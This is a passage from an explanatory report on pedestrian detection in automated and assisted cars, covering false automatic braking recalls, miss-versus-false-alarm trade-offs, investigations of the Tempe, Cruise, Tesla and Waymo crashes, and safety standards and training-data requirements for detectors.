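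People in cars have much better protection at that speed. Using German crash data, Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022, *Safe speeds*) found that the risk of serious injury reaches 10% at a closing speed of 29 km/h for pedestrians, 48 km/h for motorcyclists and 112 km/h for car drivers. Their risk curves cover impacts with the front of another car, so they are only a rough guide to rear-end crashes, but the gap is large enough to show that a motorcyclist following too closely has much less margin than a car driver.

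American regulators have collected thousands of reports of false braking. The largest case covers about 3 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords. Carrier Management (2024) reported that NHTSA had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step the agency must take before it can demand a recall. Many owners told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal, while Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records the same complaints from owners of two other Honda models, and the agency has a file with the same title on the Volkswagen Atlas. Nissan had already offered Rogue owners a free software update when NHTSA opened an investigation, according to Claims Journal (2019).

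Heavy trucks also have this problem. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes Daimler trucks that may misidentify an object and stop unexpectedly. Daimler says the vast majority of these events are very short and slow the truck by about five miles per hour.

Hyundai recalled cars in May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the camera software was "conservatively tuned" and braked earlier than drivers expected. The remedy is new software that brakes closer to when a driver would. That should reduce needless stops, but it also gives up some of the margin in a real emergency, and the report contains no estimate of that loss.

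| Vehicles, and year of the report | Number of vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Injuries or injury incidents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, 2019 | over 550,000 | over 840 | 14 | 5 | Claims Journal |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2024 | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 | Carrier Management |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2024 | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | 4 | NHTSA |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2025 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 | NHTSA |
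| Daimler trucks, 2025 | about 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 | NHTSA |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2026 | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | 4 | NHTSA |

Among the cars, at most about one report in 60 involved a crash. For the trucks it was one in 14, and one of those reports involved a death. Most of these figures are based on allegations, and they cover braking for vehicles and other objects as well as for pedestrians, so they can't show how often a pedestrian detector was at fault. Many drivers probably never report a brief false stop, but they are more likely to report a crash, so the true share of false stops that end in a crash is probably lower than these figures suggest.

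The six cases list a total of about 120 injuries or injury incidents among 4.6 million vehicles. NHTSA expects its braking rule to prevent or reduce more than 24,000 non-fatal injuries a year, most of them not involving these vehicles. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, but false braking would have to be enormously under-reported to cancel out the benefit.

The largest set of complaints, about 25,900 reports of "phantom braking" from Tesla drivers, led to no recall. Drivers reported that their cars slowed sharply on open roads with nothing ahead while using cruise control or Autopilot, which are separate from Tesla's emergency braking. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Many described sunny days with shadows on the road, and some of the data was consistent with Tesla's removal of radar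 in mid-2021. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 after finding no crashes, but said that this did not rule out a defect (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

A false alarm that hurts nobody can still lead to deaths later if the driver responds by switching the function off. The IIHS estimates a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes. If one driver in ten switched off a system that achieved this, the reduction across all the cars would fall to about 24%, assuming those drivers faced the same risks as everyone else. A more sensitive setting would have to prevent enough extra crashes to make up the difference.

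In November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline for its braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had progressed less than expected and the extra time would make systems "reliable, and trusted by American drivers", as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. A delay avoids some false alarms but also means more years of new cars that may miss pedestrians in the dark.

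### Weighing one error against the other

A system should brake when the expected harm of not braking exceeds the expected harm of braking unnecessarily. If p is the probability that a person is in danger, M the harm of a miss and F the harm of a false alarm, the system should brake when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M).

If hitting someone does 100 times as much harm as a needless emergency stop, a car with no driver should brake whenever the probability p that a pedestrian is in its path exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If an attentive driver would avoid nine out of ten of the collisions that the software missed, a miss does only a tenth as much harm on average, and the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. If the driver has grown complacent and would avoid only half of them, the threshold falls to about 2%. The ratio of 100 is invented, and p has to be a true probability, which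 a detector's raw confidence score often isn't. But whatever the ratio, the software should brake more readily when the driver is less reliable.

Removing the driver also makes false alarms worse, because nobody can press the accelerator to override them. At a limit of 1%, a driverless car could make up to 99 needless emergency stops for each necessary one among its least certain cases, and it would quickly become a hazard to the traffic behind.

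Braking earlier and more gently avoids much of this conflict. NHTSA considers it unlikely that extra braking of less than 0.25 g, about 2.5 m/s², could lead to a crash. At that rate, a car doing 50 km/h needs about 46 metres to stop, including the half-second delay. A driverless car can therefore start slowing for a doubtful detection at little risk. Emergency braking comes later and is much harder, so a false alarm is more dangerous.

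### When the detector finds the person but gets something else wrong

Besides missing people and raising false alarms, the software may detect a person but put them in the wrong place. Suppose it overestimates every distance by 10% and waits until the last moment to brake. It will start its response when the person seems to be 19 metres away but is really at 17.3 metres, and the car will hit them at 19 km/h. An error to the side can be just as serious. If someone is standing on the kerb and the software places them half a metre into the road, the car may brake unnecessarily.

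A wrong estimate of a pedestrian's speed can delay the decision to brake. For example, a man three metres from a car's path, walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, will reach it in two seconds. If the car is 28 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h, it will reach the same point at the same time. But if the software estimates his speed at one metre per second, it predicts that the car will pass a second before he gets there. If it takes one second to correct the mistake, the car hits him at 33 km/h, even though the detector found him in every image.

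The consequences of a wrong category depend on how the software uses it. An emergency braking system may stop for any solid object in its path, in which case mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist matters little. But if the software classifies a woman at the kerb as a lamp post, it will predict that she will stay there, and it may not start braking until she is in the road.

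## What investigators found when automated cars hit pedestrians

Automated cars record what their sensors pick up and what their software does in response, so investigators can often reconstruct a crash almost moment by moment. The fullest public reconstruction is of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car killed a woman. Later crashes in San Francisco and Santa Monica involved cars with nobody at the wheel. A federal investigation of Tesla covers cars in which the software drives while the owner has to watch the road.

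### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, obtained the car's data and published the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

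The car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them reported a fault. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The car needed less than half that distance to stop, even within the braking limits Uber had set.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
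| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
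| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its category and previous positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. But whenever an object's category changed, the software discarded its previous positions. Each time it relabelled a woman who was walking steadily towards the car's lane, it therefore treated her as a new object with no known movement.

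Uber's software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people crossed between junctions, but its software did not properly allow for this hazard. The company trained its operators for it, and they told investigators that they encountered it routinely.

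With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around the object on the right. By 1.2 seconds it was too late to do that, and avoiding Herzberg would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s². The software then held back its response for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had designed this delay for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it wanted time for the software to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before the impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

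Besides imposing the one-second wait, Uber limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, compared with about 23 mph under the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash. On Monfort and Mueller's risk curve, someone of Herzberg's age has a 35% risk of death at the higher speed and a 2% risk at the lower.

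The Volvo had its own emergency braking with pedestrian detection, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its own system working. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-created the crash on a track with a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it.

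Cameras alone would have left much less time to react. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact. To stop from 44 mph before hitting her, a car braking as hard as the road allowed would have had about 0.9 seconds after she became visible to confirm she was there and start braking.

### The person who was supposed to be watching

The operator was Uber's last safeguard, and the car's inward-facing camera recorded where she was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked only after the impact.

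The road was brighter than it looks in the car's video. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The colleague was easier to see because the officer knew what to look for. NTSB investigators made a more cautious estimate, allowing for drivers watching their own lane through the bend before the crash site. They concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop.

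The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. That ranking is debatable, because the board also cites research showing that people monitor automation badly and notice its failures less often when failures are rare. A more reliable detector can therefore make its supervisor more likely to miss the failures that remain. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Some loss of attention was predictable, although watching television went far beyond that.

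Uber had also weakened its supervision. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one watching the road and the other making notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin videos, although the company had found 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Nobody appears to have checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

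When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second wait. The software now kept an object's previous positions when its category changed, and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. Engineers can usually prevent a repeat of a crash when they know exactly how it happened, so the simulation is weaker evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

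### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet underneath it, as Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports. She survived with serious injuries. The taxi carried cameras, radar and lidar.

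Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the crash and the company's later dealings with regulators. It also hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the software had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the other car hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

The more serious failure came after the taxi hit her. Carrier Management lists three errors from Exponent's analysis: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Together, these errors led the taxi to drive on instead of making an emergency stop. It had registered a side collision and was programmed to respond by pulling over out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another vehicle, because a car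 stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but it is extremely dangerous when someone is underneath the car.

A driver who saw a woman fall in front of the bonnet would assume she was still there, even when she was out of sight. Sensors designed to cover the road around a car cover the space beneath it poorly. The software therefore needed a rule that a person who disappears at the moment of a collision may be under the car, and that the car must not move until someone has checked.

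Exponent wrote a second-by-second account, but outsiders can check only part of it. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the published analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The findings still have some credibility because they are unflattering to the company that paid for them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. Luu, who published a condensed version of the law firm's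 report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. If so, regulators can't expect a technology company to disclose the worst part of a crash without being asked.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's camera-only Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility, after reports of four crashes. NHTSA says that in one of them, on 28 November 2023, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation now covers nine crashes.

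The alleged defect is in the software that should warn the driver when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view, which is a narrower problem than failing to detect people. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, any warning came immediately before the impact, too late to be of much use.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the warning software the next day. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently. NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting.

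NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency was examining six more possible incidents, according to Electrek. In July NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. By early December 2026 the agency had announced no recall.

The agency asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requests any studies of how this affected drivers. It also asks how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether doing so made the software miss more real hazards.

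The agency also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, he answered a user's question about texting while FSD was driving with "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they needed to intervene. Uber's operator broke a written rule against using her phone, whereas a Tesla owner may get contradictory instructions from the company itself.

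Of all these cases, this one comes closest to a simple failure to detect a pedestrian. But NHTSA's published findings contain no second-by-second account of the fatal crash, so they do not show whether the cameras captured a usable image of the pedestrian. They also do not establish that an earlier warning would have saved the person's life.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

During morning drop-off on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one in the driver's seat hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to the notice NHTSA (2026) issued to open its investigation.

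Waymo's cars of this generation use cameras, radar and lidar. The company says its system detected the child as soon as they emerged from behind the SUV (KFI AM 640, *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation*, 2026). Waymo wrote in a blog post that the car was travelling at 17 mph at that point (Hawkins, *Waymo robotaxi hits child school santa monica nhtsa*, 2026). It says the car then braked hard and hit the child at less than 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

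The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver watching the road. The model estimates when that driver would respond to a sudden hazard, and the impact speed is calculated from the braking that follows. Waymo did not publish the reaction time or braking rate it used for this estimate, though the result depends heavily on them. If the car and the modelled driver both brake at 8 m/s², the car slows from 17 to 6 mph in 3.2 metres, while the driver slows from 17 to 14 mph in 1.2 metres. The driver therefore starts braking two metres closer to the pedestrian, about a quarter of a second later at 17 mph.

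That is a plausible advantage for software over a person, and many real drivers are less attentive than the one in the model. But the comparison also assumes that the human would have approached at 17 mph. At 12 mph, a driver with the same reaction time and braking would have stopped before reaching the child. A driver who saw other children, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might well have slowed down before the child appeared.

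NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the children and the parked vehicles (EVMagz, 2026). The agency reached no conclusion in its opening notice, and most of what is public about the car's behaviour comes from Waymo. By Waymo's account, detection worked almost perfectly, and any fault lay in how the car drove before there was anyone to detect.

### Why few of these crashes began with a failure to see

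The cars in Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica each had three kinds of sensor, so at least one would almost always have detected a person in the open. The software failed when it had to infer something the sensors had not measured: that a person pushing a bicycle would keep walking, that a woman who had vanished was under the car, or that a child might be hidden behind an SUV. Human drivers often get these right because they know how people behave, and better sensors would not have given the software that knowledge.

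The companies also relied on backups that were weaker than they assumed. Uber delayed braking for one second because an operator was there to act, and Tesla's system depends on a driver who may get no useful warning. Supervision is weakest in such moments because the person has to notice a rare failure, understand it and respond within a few seconds, some of which the software has already used.

These cases can't show how often cars simply fail to detect a pedestrian. They became public because someone was hurt and a regulator or the company investigated. If an ordinary car's emergency braking system fails to detect a pedestrian, the police will usually record that the driver did not stop in time, and the car may keep no record of what its camera missed.

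Whether a car detected a pedestrian also depends on how detection is defined. Uber's car tracked an object at Herzberg's position for most of the 5.6 seconds before the crash, so its sensors had detected her. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, so a test that counted only pedestrian classifications would have recorded a miss every time.

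## Setting safety requirements for the detector and its training data

A safety requirement is a testable statement of what a component must do for the car to be acceptably safe. A requirement for a pedestrian detector should settle questions in advance, such as whether tracking a woman as a "bicycle" counts as detecting her. Engineers start with a safety target for the whole car, work out what the detector must do to meet it, and then decide what the training images must contain.

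### How safe is safe enough

One common target is that a car must pose no unreasonable risk, which gives engineers no number to aim for. The phrase is part of the definition of vehicle safety in American law. According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, NHTSA applies it mainly by investigating defects and breaches of its standards, so the judgement usually comes after the cars are on the road. It comes earlier under the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, because manufacturers must document that a system is free of unreasonable safety risks to get it approved.

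Another target is to be safer than the average driver. In 2017, a German government ethics commission said that automated driving was justified only if it promised less harm than human driving. But the average includes drunk drivers. American drivers cover roughly 510 million miles for each pedestrian killed, and 15% of fatal pedestrian crashes involve a driver over the alcohol limit. If those drivers cover only a tiny share of the miles, everyone else averages about 600 million miles per pedestrian death. A car could also be safer than the average driver overall but worse than human drivers at avoiding children or people in wheelchairs.

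Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and making Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. British courts already convict people of careless driving when they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver, but engineers still have to translate that standard into speeds, distances and error rates.

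The choice of safety target can change how a crash is judged. If Waymo's estimate for the Santa Monica crash is right, its car did better than an average driver would have at the same speed. But it may still have done worse than a careful driver, who might have approached the school more slowly. To decide whether the risk was unreasonable, a regulator could consider how significant the drawbacks of a lower speed near schools would have been.

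Many Americans want automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 adults, 68% said safety standards should be stricter for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules combine two of these targets by requiring a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

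The rules come in two versions because countries regulate cars under two treaties. The global technical regulation passed by consensus, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the UK, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations. It doesn't bind carmakers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start putting some or all of it into national law, or explain in writing why it can't.

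The other version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. It was still a draft in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month.

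Both versions rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars on the road than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers also have to explain what they mean by a competent and careful driver. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets them use a model of a driver, a description of good behaviour or a mixture, and does not rank these options. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

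This flexibility lets the rules cover very different vehicles, but it also lets a manufacturer choose a comparison that suits its car. Consumer Reports argues that comparing a car with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria that both the manufacturer and the regulator can check.

### What the ISO standards require

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken wire, a failing memory chip or a programming mistake. It grades each hazard by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A higher grade requires stricter development and testing. In a pedestrian detector, the standard works well for the computer that runs the neural network, where a memory error could corrupt the weights. But the network can also miss a pedestrian when every part is working as designed.

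ISO 21448 covers that kind of failure. It requires developers to look for weaknesses in the intended design and for conditions that trigger them, such as low sun or a dark coat on an unlit road. They must then reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. The Tempe crash fits this standard better than ISO 26262, because Uber's sensors reported no fault and its software discarded Herzberg's previous positions by design.

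Si, Krini and colleagues argue in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions* that ISO 21448 focuses on driver assistance and can't cover cars that must keep themselves safe after a failure. Their objection concerns the 2019 edition. It is weaker against the 2022 edition, which covers all levels of automation but still doesn't specify how well a neural network has to perform.

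ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers must define the range of inputs the system will face and trace each of its safety requirements to the needs of the car or to a known weakness. They must also analyse how gaps in the data could lead to unsafe behaviour. If the system meets a requirement only for some inputs, they must tell the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle, who might prevent the car from being driven in thick fog, for example. The developers set the acceptable error rates themselves and must justify them.

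### A worked example with stop signs

Richard Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a camera-based detector of stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. From the number of signs the car will meet, they calculate the allowed chance of missing any one of them. They then consider the camera's frame rate, the car's speed and its braking to set three requirements:

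- The detector must find a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one in more than 99% of images.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The first requirement has a serious gap because it accepts both a detector that misses each sign in one image out of 20 and one that misses one sign in 20 completely but finds the others every time. The first detector is nearly harmless, because the car gets many images of each sign, but a car using the second will drive straight through some junctions. The false-alarm limit also depends on later software. At ten images a second, an error in 1% of images means a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the car shouldn't brake in response to a single detection.

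Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one target for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Missed pedestrians, false alarms and badly placed bounding boxes all lower this score. Developers must show that reaching 0.90 satisfies all three requirements, which is difficult because a good result on one kind of error can hide a poor result on another.

The network must reach the same score across a list of conditions: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of general lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. The training data must include every viable combination of these levels, out of a total of 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, but one image of each type in each combination would require more than 74,000. Some combinations may be impossible, but even a short list of conditions soon requires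 more data than developers can easily collect.

In the example, the developers have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. Their photographs come from Germany, so they remove images of signs that aren't used on British roads. The remaining images are relevant, but British signs that Germany lacks are still missing. The developers also have too few pictures of some wildlife warnings, so they merge these into one category. This balances the categories, but the detector can no longer tell the merged signs apart. That may be harmless for wildlife warnings, but merging wheelchair users with other pedestrians would hide how often the detector misses wheelchair users, the group whose miss rate developers most need to know.

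People who did not develop the network then create separate test images, including difficult combinations such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The chosen network's score stays at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 in artificially altered images. Hawkins wants the network to do at least as well in fog as a competent driver, but a test on images alone can't show what a driver would see.

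### From a crossing to a detector

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed public example of these requirements for pedestrian detection. The team worked at Bosch and the University of York, and York researchers also developed AMLAS, a method for building the safety case of a learned component. The paper's requirement for the whole car is "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing", where "Ego" is the usual engineering name for the car under study.

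The car drives itself on British roads in daylight, in varying weather. It has a stereo camera that takes 30 images a second, each 1,280 by 960 pixels. To keep the example simple, pedestrians cross only at the crossing. From this, Gauerhof and colleagues derive five requirements for the detector:

- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct positions.
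- It must not miss a pedestrian in more than one of every five images in a sequence.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their actual position.
- It must perform as required in every situation within the car's operating conditions.
- It must also do so when other components fail in ways that engineers have defined in advance, such as a scratched lens.

The 50 metres are meant to let a car travelling at 60 km/h stop comfortably on a damp road. The study assumes that comfortable braking slows the car by about 20 km/h every second, or 5.6 m/s². At that rate the car would stop in 25 metres, half the distance given. But that is about as hard as many cars can brake on a wet road, and few passengers would find it comfortable. At a gentler 2 m/s², the car would need 69 metres, so a detector that only just met the requirement would find the pedestrian too late for a comfortable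 stop.

"Close to" the crossing means within one metre, and the study assumes that anyone further away won't cross before the car arrives. But a car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to cover 50 metres, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.2 metres in that time. Someone four metres from the crossing could therefore be on it when the car gets there. The car has to keep checking after the 50-metre point, and the detector needs either a wider search area or a prediction of where people are going.

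The allowance for misses is based on the car's design. The computer may be too slow to find every object in every image, and the next component ignores changes that last only one image. Five images take a sixth of a second, during which the car travels 2.8 metres. The position limit has less support, because the study's only justification is that 50 centimetres gives a sufficient safety margin. At 50 metres, that error is 1% of the distance.

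### Requirements for the training data

The detector learns from example images, so developers also have to turn its performance requirements into requirements for those images. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 of these, numbered 4 to 17, and grouped them by whether they make the data relevant, complete, accurate or balanced. They then checked JAAD, a public dataset that researchers had filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe, against these requirements.

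| Property | What the data must contain | Did JAAD meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Roads seen from a vehicle, with types of crossing found in the UK | No: no UK locations or pelican crossings |
| Relevant | The kinds of pedestrian who use UK crossings | No: it lacked disabled people, a range of ethnicities, umbrellas and waterproof jackets |
| Relevant | Images like those from the car's own camera, taken from a similar position | Yes |
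| Complete | A sufficient range of weather and light | Partly: rain and snow, but no fog or sunset |
| Complete | A sufficient range of pedestrians | Partly: various ages and heights, but nobody running |
| Complete | A sufficient range of distances, up to the one at which the car must decide | No: most people were very close |
| Complete | A sufficient range of partly hidden people | Partly: some examples, but more may be needed |
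| Complete | A sufficient range of images showing the effects of known failures | No: none |
| Accurate | Boxes that contain the whole person and are at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension, with every pedestrian correctly labelled | Unknown: little information on how anyone checked the labels |
| Balanced | Comparable numbers of examples for each relevant class and feature | Not shown |

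Five of the 14 requirements use the word "sufficient" without a number, so an assessor can't test them as written. The BSI example avoids this by requiring every viable combination, but the resulting list is enormous. A practical requirement would probably name the riskiest combinations, such as a child half hidden behind a parked car in rain, and set a minimum number of different people and places for each. Counting only images would be misleading, because one video can supply hundreds of nearly identical pictures of the same child.

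The limits on box size matter because the detector learns from these boxes and developers measure its errors against them. If a car estimated distance from a person's apparent height, a box 10% too tall would make someone 50 metres away seem about 4.5 metres closer, which is nine times the 50-centimetre error allowed. The stereo camera in the study avoids this problem by comparing two views, but a car with a single camera might need tighter limits.

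Gauerhof and colleagues also trained a detector on JAAD. Its log-average miss rate, the share of people missed averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, was 29% for people at least 50 pixels tall. The rate was 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. Distant people look smaller, so the detector did worst in the cases closest to the 50-metre requirement. With the camera from the earlier example of the woman stepping off the kerb, a 1.7-metre adult at 50 metres would be 34 pixels tall, smaller than anyone in these results.

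The researchers could not check the limit of one miss in five images because they lacked the software to follow each person through a video. They also could not test worn lenses. Because the images came from only five locations, they could not show that the detector would work in new places. The study found that a public image collection was inadequate for this car, and the written requirements showed what was missing. The study did not show that a detector meeting all the requirements would make the car safe.

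### Which misses matter

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, call the crossing study compelling but say it offers no general way to connect a requirement for the car with one for the detector. They start with a dangerous situation, work out which sequence of errors would cause a crash, and count only errors that could contribute to that crash. For a car approaching a crossing, they would count missing a woman about to step into its path, but not missing a man walking away behind it.

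Salay and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that processes ten frames a second. The car keeps braking until the detector has missed the vehicle nine times in a row, because the tracking software keeps the vehicle's position in memory until then. From the physics of braking and a simulation, they calculate that the shortest interruption in braking that could cause a crash is 0.48 seconds, or five more frames. The detector must therefore miss the vehicle in at least 9 + 5 = 14 consecutive frames before a crash is possible.

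They then measure misses in single frames. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scenes and in 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To allow for chance, they use upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, and if each miss is independent, the chance of at least 14 misses is:

P = Σ (from k = 14 to 55) C(55, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55 − k)

Here p is the chance of a miss in one frame, and C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. P is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighting these by how often each kind of scene occurs gives an overall limit of about 1 in 10,000 approaches.

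The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they contribute almost 90% of this risk because 67 scenes are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. Collecting more crowded scenes could lower the calculated risk without changing the detector.

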